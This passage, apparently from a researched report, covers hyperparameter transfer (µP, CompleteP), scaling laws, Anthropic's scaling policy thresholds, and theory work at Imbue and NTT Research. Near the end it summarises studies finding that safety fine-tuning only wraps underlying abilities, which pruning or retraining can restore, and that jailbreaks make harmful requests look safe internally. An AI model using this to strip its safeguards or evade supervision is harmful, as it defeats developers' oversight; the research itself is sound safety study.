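For the block to change the signal by 1/L, each Δ must be of size L^(α−1). The last term is then L^(α−1) times the size of the others. With α = ½ and 100 blocks, it is a tenth of their size, and it becomes negligible as depth grows. Each block then responds almost linearly to its own weights, which is a form of lazy training caused by depth instead of width. With α = 1, all three terms remain comparable at any depth.

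The researchers tested the prediction on transformers with 2 to 128 layers; Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model has 126. The best learning rate and initial scale stayed the same across depths only when α = 1. They then trained larger models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the amount that makes the best use of compute. The table gives results for models with about 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the parameters that convert between words and numbers.

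| Shape | Loss, µP | Loss, CompleteP | Computing saved | Average test score, µP | Average test score, CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% | 52.0% | 54.3% |

The 34.4% saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the 179-layer model was still worse than the 32-layer model with ordinary µP. For most developers, the relevant figure is 11.8%. Deep, narrow models are useful mainly on hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time. Cerebras's machines can do this, so the company had a commercial reason to make such models more efficient.

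CompleteP also had the lowest loss when the team trained smaller models on 200 tokens per parameter, which is closer to how companies train models for heavy use. But with 300 million parameters and 24 layers, its loss was only slightly lower than µP's, at 2.443 compared with 2.451.

### Which companies use the rules

Several developers have described using µP or something like it to train models. Cerebras trained a µP version of its openly released Cerebras-GPT models in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported in 2025 that it had used a customised µP for Falcon-H1, a family of language models with up to 34 billion parameters.

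Meta's connection to µP is less certain. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a technique called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale, and claimed that the chosen values transferred well across width, depth, batch size and training length. µP and its extensions have the same aim, and the name MetaP also suggests a connection, but Meta did not publish the rules.

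The claim that OpenAI used µP for GPT-4 is a rumour with some circumstantial support. OpenAI researchers helped run the GPT-3 experiment, and one of them, Jakub Pachocki, later led GPT-4's development. OpenAI withheld the training method from its technical report on GPT-4. Yang and Igor Babuschkin, who also worked on the GPT-3 experiment, were among the founders of xAI in 2023. xAI therefore probably knew µP well, but that is not evidence that any particular Grok model used it.

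*Don't be lazy* mentions using CompleteP to train large, state-of-the-art language models only as a plan. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 rarely disclose initial weights or learning rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many use either method.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

µP rests on a limit of infinite width, but engineers tune models that are only a few hundred neurons wide. For transfer to be useful, the small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled near the value for infinite width. It must also be narrow enough that its loss has not settled, or there would be no reason to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* shows by experiment that such widths exist and admits that the theory does not explain why. The paper suggests rough minimums for the small model, such as a width of 256, a depth of 4 and 5,000 training steps.

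*Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data there is, which µP does not take into account. *Tensor Programs V* and CompleteP also scale it differently. In AdamW, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. When width grows from 256 to 4,096, the learning rate for hidden weights falls by a factor of 16. *Tensor Programs V* keeps the decay setting constant, so the shrinkage per step also falls by a factor of 16. CompleteP multiplies the decay setting by 16 to cancel this, so a decay of 0.1 becomes 1.6.

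The proofs also assume that training length stays fixed as models grow, whereas companies train larger models on more data. In the GPT-3 experiment, the search results were similar for 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, but the final run was almost 19 times as long as the 16-billion-token search. The Cerebras experiments at 20 tokens per parameter suggest that transfer still works when data grows with the model. They also showed that models trained this way are much less sensitive to the learning rate.

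The method was still untested on fine-tuning when Microsoft announced it, and the company expected difficulties because small data sets make overfitting more likely. Implementation errors are another problem, since one wrongly scaled layer can spoil the transfer. Other researchers found mistakes even in CompleteP's official code, which the team then corrected. *Tensor Programs V* recommends checking an implementation by training models of several widths for a few steps and seeing whether the signals in any layer grow or shrink with width.

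### Predictable training and safety

*Tensor Programs V* and *Don't be lazy* measured loss, accuracy and compute. Neither tested whether a model was honest or followed its developers' intentions. Simon and colleagues describe the transfer of settings from small to large models as one practical benefit that theory has begun to provide, and discuss safety separately as a future benefit.

The Microsoft work came closest to a safety method in its diagnosis of failed training runs. When a language model with 6 billion parameters repeatedly became unstable, the researchers used µP's rules in reverse to copy its settings to a model with 100 million parameters, and reproduced the instability. In another case, they copied settings from a transformer of width 8,192 to one of width 256 and traced the failure to exploding values in self-attention. Debugging the small model was much faster. A safety team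 would like to reproduce deception or a dangerous skill in a small model in the same way, but these failures came from the size of numbers inside the network, which is what µP controls.

µP could also make safety experiments fairer. If researchers compare small and large models and find that the larger ones deceive people more often, they need to know that poor tuning of some of the models did not cause the difference. Microsoft made a similar point about scaling research in general, where it expected µP to remove a confounding variable. This is a plausible use, but it would improve the comparison without explaining the deception.

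A more ambitious argument is that safety researchers could test small models to predict how large ones will behave. *Scaling neural networks*, a set of lecture slides by Pehlevan, one of CompleteP's designers, connects safety to the question of when new capabilities appear as models grow, but warns that not everything is predictable from small scale. The success of µP gives the argument little support, because as models get wider, the best learning rate stops changing well before the function they learn does. Safety researchers therefore cannot assume that a model with 6.7 billion parameters will behave like the 40-million-parameter model from which an engineer took its learning rate.

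## Scaling laws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts how far a model's loss will fall as its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it increases. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who all trained in physics, developed the best-known scaling laws at OpenAI. In 2021 they and several colleagues founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where all three have been responsible for safety policy.

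### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Amodei came to scaling laws from safety research. In 2016, while at Google Brain, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others. He then led safety research at OpenAI before becoming its vice president of research. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) lists Amodei at OpenAI and Kaplan at both OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, and says McCandlish did the work as an OpenAI Fellow. The main study of language models was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Its note on contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with leading the research and Amodei with guidance throughout.

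Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Kaplan (2023) described himself as a co-founder and chief science officer in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, which he submitted to a United States Senate forum on AI risk. McCandlish was chief technology officer and also Responsible Scaling Officer, the person who carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

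Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments, and proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. These careers put the physicists very close to safety work, but they do not show that the physicists' theory shaped any particular safety decision.

### The gradient noise scale

The 2018 paper was about training efficiency. At each training step, the computer estimates the gradient from a batch of examples instead of the whole data set. Splitting a large batch across many chips saves time, but above a certain size, a larger batch mostly wastes computation. Engineers found that size by trial and error. It was tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, but millions of game steps for a system that played the video game Dota 2.

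McCandlish and colleagues compared the signal in the gradient with its noise. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible examples, and let V be the variance of the gradient from one example, added up over all the parameters. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to V/B. The noise is then as large as the signal when V/B equals the squared length of G, which happens at a batch size of

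B_noise = V / |G|²

This is the simple form of the gradient noise scale. The full form also accounts for the curvature of the loss, but the two usually differ only by a small constant factor.

A noisier gradient calls for a smaller step. With the best step size for each batch, the expected improvement in the loss is

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. A batch of 100 achieves 9% of the maximum progress per step, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%. Each tenfold increase in batch size requires ten times as much computing per step, but the first multiplies progress per step by 5.5 and the second by only 1.8.

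The researchers tested the prediction on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and games. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. It also grew during training as the loss fell, so the best batch size is larger late in a run than at the start. The derivation rests on what the paper calls "many unfounded assumptions", so the experiments are better evidence for the formula than the mathematics.

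### Power laws for language models

For the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that convert between words and numbers. The data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one law for models with ample data and another for large models with limited data:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

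Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and L is the average loss per token, so e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the token that actually comes next.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first law gives

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. For a model with 15 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest in the study, it predicts a loss of 1.93 and a probability of about 14%. The returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,100 times as many parameters.

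The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, although its depth-to-width ratio was more than 20 times smaller. A theory of network shape, such as the one from Meta, can therefore improve the loss fairly little within the usual range of shapes. But a 3% improvement still matters at this scale, because by the law for N, a developer would need about 50% more parameters to gain as much by size alone.

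Kaplan and his colleagues found these laws by measurement rather than deriving them. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Hooke, which physicists also found before they could explain them. Simon and colleagues also list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory.

### Chinchilla's correction

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must trade model size against data. Kaplan and colleagues used the laws to recommend putting most of any increase in computing into size. With ten times the computing, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as much data.

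At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded, unlike the earlier study, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing, both should be about 3.2 times larger. Using three methods, they estimated that the best model size grows as computing to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with that study's 0.73.

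Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower during training. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked less effective than it was. Many of OpenAI's models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

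The DeepMind team then tested the new advice on a model called Chinchilla, which used the same computing budget as the company's earlier Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both of the larger models on a wide range of tests and was cheaper to run. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter that the Cerebras experiments followed comes from its ratio. The rule gives the best choice only for a fixed training budget, and a company that expects heavy use may save more by training a smaller model for longer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the third of DeepMind's estimates from partly reconstructed data, found that the estimate's confidence intervals were implausibly narrow.

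Extrapolating from small models is risky even when the trends are smooth. Kaplan and colleagues fitted such trends over many orders of magnitude, but a choice about the training schedule made their advice wrong.

### Why the loss follows a power law

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a theory that distinguishes two kinds of scaling, depending on which resource is in short supply. Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee were at Google, where Bahri and Lee had worked on infinitely wide networks. Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma listed their affiliation as the physics and astronomy department at Johns Hopkins.

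Variance-limited scaling appears when one resource stays fixed and the other becomes very large. Suppose a small network trains on more and more data. Its final weights depend on which examples it receives, and the resulting random differences in the weights typically scale as 1/√D. Their direct effects on the loss cancel on average, which leaves an effect proportional to their square, 1/D. Doubling the data therefore halves the gap between the loss and the limit it approaches. If the data stay fixed and the network widens, the gap shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width, for the same reason that Yaida's corrections come in powers of 1/n. The exponent is 1 in both cases, whatever the data or the network's design.

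To test this, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger data sets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The measured exponents were close to 1 for several data sets, network designs and loss functions.

Resolution-limited scaling appears when the other resource is practically unlimited. An image has thousands of pixels, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways, such as lighting and viewing angle. Let d be that number of ways. If D examples are spread over a space of d dimensions, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that draws nearly straight lines between examples makes an error proportional to the square of that distance, and squaring the error gives

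loss ∝ D^(−4/d)

Ten times as much data cuts the loss to a tenth in 4 dimensions, but by only 21% in 40 dimensions. A similar argument applies to the number of parameters. These figures use an exponent of 4/d, which assumes that both the network and the true function are smooth. The team proved only a weaker bound, with an exponent of 1/d.

The researchers tested this directly in teacher–student experiments, where they could set d by choosing the number of inputs to the teacher. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The relationship was less clear for real photographs. Adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent, but merging the 100 categories of one data set into broader ones did not. The researchers took this as a sign that networks mostly learn the structure of the images rather than the particular task.

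The theory thus has less support in the resolution-limited regime, which Bahri and colleagues describe as closer to how engineers train networks. Its key prediction for that regime held clearly only on artificial data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two kinds of scaling are not separate regimes, since performance always scales one way with the scarce resource and the other way with the plentiful one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of safety problems, counts at least three rival explanations of resolution-limited scaling. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it remains unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

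The paper is unusual evidence of close ties between physics-style theory teams and AI safety. Google's theorists wrote it with a physicist who co-founded a safety-focused company in the same year, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, partly supported Kaplan and Sharma. However, the paper studied the loss of neural networks rather than their safety.

### From loss to dangerous abilities

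OpenAI made the most direct attempt to forecast models' abilities from scaling laws. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how it predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and argued that such forecasts matter for safety. But the report also included a test on which extrapolating from smaller models failed, because larger models had been doing worse and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

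A model's loss can fall smoothly while its ability at a task rises suddenly. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts, while one with 99% accuracy per step completes it in 82%. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability result from the choice of measure in this way. If so, forecasters could track accuracy on the individual steps instead, provided they knew which steps a dangerous task required.

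The loss is also averaged over all of the test text. If one token in a million concerns the production of a pathogen, the loss on those tokens could fall from 5 to 1 and lower the average by only 0.000004, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

Whether a model will use an ability to do harm is harder still to predict. The loss rewards a model for predicting dishonest text as much as honest text, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour afterwards. Falling loss therefore does not by itself predict dangerous behaviour. (Other theorists have since measured how the incoherence of a model's errors changes with scale, which is closer to what a safety team needs.)

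### Thresholds in policy and law

Anthropic tied safety testing to scaling in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to test for dangerous abilities whenever a model's "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in method, had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a safety margin, so that a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested would still fall short of the dangerous level.

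Under Kaplan's scaling law for compute, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.050, so four times the compute lowers the loss by about 7%, and six times by about 9%. These checkpoints were therefore close together in loss. But the margin depended on the probability that a model with 9% lower loss could help someone make a weapon, which the law does not give.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin from the 2024 version of its policy but kept the fourfold trigger. In place of the margin, it called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect test results. The company acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, because existing techniques could not give confident predictions, and that it had relied on rough estimates instead (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly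 with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

The February 2026 version mentions the fourfold trigger only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and adds a discussion when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. One threshold still treats progress as a measurable rate. A model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers.

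Explaining why it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2026) called pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and conceded that the science of evaluation could not establish whether some models had passed them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the new reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

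Lawmakers still use thresholds for training compute, though Anthropic no longer does. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the European threshold corresponds to a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, and the Californian one to a model with about 910 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens.

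Scaling laws support rules that set computing thresholds, because more computing generally means a more capable model, and a regulator can estimate computing before training starts. But Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher, even though both used the same amount of computing. A threshold can therefore select models for closer inspection, but it cannot rank them by danger. The rules use round numbers and none of the fitted exponents, so the research influenced them only in a general way, at most.

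### The dispute over speeding up AI

Some safety researchers think that work of this kind does more harm than good. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should avoid advancing general capabilities, because doing so brings dangerous systems closer. Their argument was about safety research in general, but it applies to scaling laws because a developer who can predict the return on a larger model has a better reason to pay for one.

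There is good evidence that scaling laws encouraged developers to train larger models, and much of it comes from the researchers themselves. Bahri, Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scaling laws had played a significant role in motivating the largest models of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise attributed the race to larger models to the 2020 scaling-law study. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that its founders' scaling results had helped justify training GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues also used their Chinchilla model to show developers how to train a better model with the same compute budget.

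Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, took the opposite view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that publishing what models can do reduces overall risk, even if it attracts investment, because companies and governments prepare better for systems they understand. Slower progress now could also allow a more sudden jump later, when developers catch up.

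In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and their colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged both that predictable gains drive rapid development and that the unpredictability of specific abilities makes the consequences hard to foresee. This weakens Christiano's case as applied to scaling laws, because they predict the loss well, and the loss is more useful to an investor than to a safety team.

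How much the research sped up AI development is uncertain. Joel Hestness, who later helped design CompleteP, had published power laws for several kinds of network with colleagues at Baidu in 2017, so others would probably have found the laws for language models before long. But OpenAI had the results first and acted on them within months. The speed-up is therefore better documented than the benefit to safety. The clearest evidence of that benefit is a testing schedule that Anthropic used for less than two and a half years.

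## Smaller firms: Imbue and NTT Research

Imbue, a start-up in San Francisco, and NTT Research, a Californian laboratory owned by the Japanese telecommunications group NTT, both gave safety as a reason for employing theorists. Theory papers from Google, Meta and Microsoft rarely cited safety as a motivation. But neither Imbue nor NTT Research develops leading language models, which limits what their theorists can study.

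### Imbue's investment in theory

Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded Imbue in 2021 under the name Generally Intelligent. In June 2023 the company said it had enough money to pursue its research freely for a decade (Generally Intelligent, 2023). McKay reports in *Imbue Raises $200 Million to Build Reasoning Models and Autonomous Agents* that it raised another $200 million later that year at a valuation of more than $1 billion. The Astera Institute, a non-profit organisation, led the investment.

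At the time, Imbue was training its own models with more than 100 billion parameters and had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its plan covered models, experimental agents, software tools and the theory of how models learn. According to PYMNTS, the company argued that long-term safety requires a theory of deep learning. In 2024, Imbue advertised for a Theory Engineer who knew about kernels and information theory and would explain results in papers and blog posts.

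Jamie Simon joined Imbue as a research fellow while a doctoral student in physics at the University of California, Berkeley. In late 2025, he still listed that position on his website but described himself as "currently on sabbatical". In April 2026, he listed both Berkeley and Imbue as affiliations.

By then Imbue had changed course. In an essay about the change, it wrote that its leaders had realised "we'd lost our way". AI Engineer's *Imbue* describes a shift in 2026 towards small teams that release open software, including a workspace for coding agents. Imbue says in *We build tools that put software under your control* that it aims to let people understand, modify and verify their agents. Its recent uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are mostly compact conversions of other developers' models with about 4 billion parameters. Theory is less prominent in the company's plans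 than it was in 2023.

### Predicting a model's errors

Simon's best-known result from this period concerns what he calls the conservation of learnability, a topic in Imbue's *Jamie Simon, UC Berkeley* (2023). It applies to models with a fixed kernel, including very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel limit. Such a model breaks any function into patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and learns those with large eigenvalues first. Simon, Madeline Dickens, Dhruva Karkada and Michael DeWeese worked out how much of each pattern a model learns from a given number of examples.

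They define a pattern's learnability as the average share of it that the trained model reproduces. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ, it is approximately

learnability = λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is a threshold that is the same for every pattern. If the model fits its training data exactly, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to N, the number of training examples. This condition fixes κ. Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, and a different kernel can only share out the same total differently. A network design that makes some patterns easier to learn must make others harder.

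The test error then follows. If the target consists of a single pattern of size 1 and the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error is about

(1 − learnability)² × N / (N − S)

where S is the sum of the squares of all the learnabilities. The second factor accounts for random errors that the model makes on patterns absent from the target.

Suppose a kernel has one pattern with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. With 15 examples, κ is 0.1, and the learnabilities add up to 0.91 + 5 + 9.09 = 15.

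| Eigenvalue of the target pattern | Learnability, 15 examples | Test error, 15 examples | Learnability, 60 examples | Test error, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A model that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. The model trained on 15 examples fits them all perfectly, but its error on the weakest patterns is above 1.

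An engineer who knows the kernel's eigenvalues and how the target divides into patterns can use the formula to predict the typical error before any training. Simon and colleagues report that such predictions are accurate for linearised networks, and they cite several groups that derived them from 2020 onwards, so the result is not Imbue's alone. Simon and colleagues also concede that fixed-kernel theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs, because real networks learn features.

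Fine-tuning may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 and 2025 that language models stay close to the linearised regime during fine-tuning. If so, the formula could predict which new behaviours a model would learn, on average, from a small set of examples.

### Five lines of evidence

Imbue's largest recent contribution to theory was supporting *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. It paid for the retreat where the project began, but Simon is the only one of the fourteen authors to list a company affiliation. The others work at universities and non-profit institutes, including Astera. In its announcement, Imbue argued that a better theory would make AI systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolise. It did not give safety as its reason for supporting the research.

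The paper proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a theory of how networks change during training. Its evidence that such a theory is emerging comes from solvable models, infinite limits, measured laws, hyperparameters and similarities between different networks.

Among the solvable models are deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. The simplest multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If the weights start equal and training steps are very small, their product u approaches a target s at the rate

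du/dt = 2u(s − u)

If u starts at 0.001, the network reaches half of a target of 2 at time 1.9 and half of a target of 0.5 at time 6.2. A larger network with both targets therefore learns the stronger pattern first and the weaker one much later, in two distinct steps. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved larger networks of this kind exactly in the special case where the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights are aligned with the task. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first.

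The evidence from infinite limits includes the contrast between lazy and rich training. The paper goes beyond this evidence and proposes the Discretization Hypothesis, that finite networks are imperfect approximations of infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it, but they say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that engineers could not obtain in any other way.

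Of the measured laws, the edge of stability has the most complete explanation. Suppose the loss is cw²/2, where w is a weight and c is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight to

w_next = (1 − ηc)w

With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, so it settles towards 0. A curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1, so it swings more and more widely. The boundary is 2/η = 20. Jeremy Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues found in 2021 that when networks are trained on the whole data set at each step, the curvature rises towards this boundary by itself and then stays near it. Later theorists showed that it stays there because the swings push the weights towards regions of lower curvature. Theorists have not yet explained why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

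The work on hyperparameters includes µP and rules for changing the batch size. With ordinary gradient descent, doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps barely changes the course of training. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, theorists recommend scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

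The most surprising evidence is the similarity between networks. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also develop more similar internal representations as they improve. But the paper cites a 2026 study in which this apparent convergence depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity.

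### Regulation and interpretability

The paper's safety argument starts from regulation. Simon and colleagues write that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe", and hope that theory will identify the variables that matter for oversight and control. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Regulators have approved medicines on the evidence of trials before anyone knew how they worked, so a full description is not always necessary. A description must also cover what a regulator would want to know, such as whether a model helps people make weapons or evades supervision, and not only well-defined quantities like curvature and average loss.

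Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits behind a model's behaviour, is supposed to supply the missing connection. The paper lists four assumptions on which its practitioners rely:

- Linear representability: a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal signals.
- Locality: researchers can trace a feature or circuit to particular parts of the network.
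- Sparsity: each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are built from simpler modules.

If one of these assumptions fails, a safety team could inspect a model and miss something important. Simon and colleagues want to use theory to establish when each assumption holds, by deriving it from the training process and the data. There is already a reason to check the first assumption, because Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the paper, helped find language model features, such as those for the days of the week, that occupy a circle rather than a single direction.

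The paper gives clearer examples of interpretability helping theory than of theory helping interpretability. Theorists have built models to explain circuits that interpretability researchers found, such as induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its text. For how theory could help interpretability, the paper mostly proposes future work. For example, one of its ten open problems is to define a "feature" mathematically.

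### The sceptics' objections

Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice, but they answer five objections to their optimism. Their best answer addresses the objection that theorists understand only primitive networks, nothing like a large language model. They argue that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole, and cite µP, scaling laws, new optimisers and kernel methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. These are real results, although scaling laws are measurements that theorists have yet to explain. All of them improve training or analysis rather than predict what a language model will do.

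Other sceptics argue that if a theory were possible, decades of work would already have produced one. The paper answers that researchers now have far more to measure, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Researchers do have new things to measure, such as the edge of stability. The comparison with older sciences explains why a theory might take a long time but gives no reason to expect one.

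The paper largely concedes the point to those who want a theory of data instead. It describes both theories as necessary and lists a theory of natural data among its open problems. Its answer to the objection that only a model's high-level behaviour matters is less satisfactory, because that answer relies on interpretability to connect the theory of training to a model's goals, and the connection is still mostly a hope.

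The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem on its own, and that human oversight will require a theory people can read. The first reply is based on results, while the second is a forecast. The third is a good reason to want a readable theory, but such a theory would be just as useful for oversight if an AI system discovered it.

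### Symmetry at NTT Research

NTT's group began with a different problem, the energy that computing uses. In April 2025, NTT Research announced that it was separating the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group from its Physics and Informatics Lab (NTT Research, 2025). Hidenori Tanaka led the group, and the other core members were Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, a postdoctoral researcher. The parent company had an annual research and development budget of $3.6 billion. A year later, NTT Research (2026) still listed the group as one of four at its offices, and the company's website now calls the group a laboratory.

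Tanaka studied physics at Kyoto University and applied physics at Harvard, where he also leads an NTT-supported programme on the physics of intelligence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hidenori Tanaka*. The group's stated mission includes building ethics into AI "from within" instead of through "a patchwork of fine-tuning". According to its current page, NTT Research's *PAI Lab*, the group aims to understand why AI behaves as it does to make it effective and trustworthy.

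Tanaka's earlier work with Daniel Kunin, who later led the learning mechanics paper with Simon, applied a central idea of physics to neural network training. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that continuous symmetries in physical laws lead to conserved quantities. For example, energy is conserved because the laws do not change over time. Neural networks also have symmetries. Doubling the weight a entering a ReLU neuron and halving the weight b leaving it does not change the network's output.

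When the neuron is active, its effect depends only on the product ab. Gradient descent therefore changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. With very small steps, a² and b² grow by the same amount, so

a² − b² = constant

If the weights start at 2 and 1, the constant is 3. Once training has raised their product to 6, the weights must be about 2.77 and 2.16, whatever route training took. Similar laws hold for weights that feed into batch normalisation and for the query and key weights in self-attention.

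Real training takes finite steps, which break the law in a predictable way. If one step adds gb to a and ga to b, it multiplies a² − b² by 1 − g². With g = 0.1, this difference shrinks by 1% per step, so the two weights gradually become closer in size. Kunin, Tanaka and their colleagues derived such corrections in 2021 and confirmed them on an image classifier. Because the laws hold for any training data, they are unusually reliable, but they cannot be used to determine what a model has learned from particular data.

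### What safety fine-tuning changes

Tanaka and Lubana came much closer to alignment work in a 2023 study with Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and others. AI companies fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and the team wanted to know whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting letters, so they knew which abilities each network had. They then fine-tuned the networks to behave differently and examined their internal signals.

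Fine-tuning usually left the original abilities intact and added a small change on top of them, which the researchers called a wrapper. Removing a few neurons or briefly training the network further could bring an ability back. The researchers found similar effects in small language models trained on children's stories. A developer who fine-tunes a safe model for an unrelated purpose could therefore remove its safeguards by accident.

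Jain, Lubana and colleagues examined safety training more directly in 2024. They built artificial requests that combined a task with an object, as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb" do, and compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. All three methods made small changes to the weights, which separated the network's internal signals for unsafe requests from those for safe ones. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, produced signals closer to those of safe requests, so the network answered them. The researchers confirmed parts of this account on two of Meta's openly released Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

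These experiments are alignment work, and they give safety teams a specific reason to distrust a model that merely refuses. They also fit the evidence that fine-tuning changes language models only slightly, though a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The experiments mainly borrow physics' method of building a simple system and controlling every part of it, and they did not need the conservation laws.

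### Open publication and limited access

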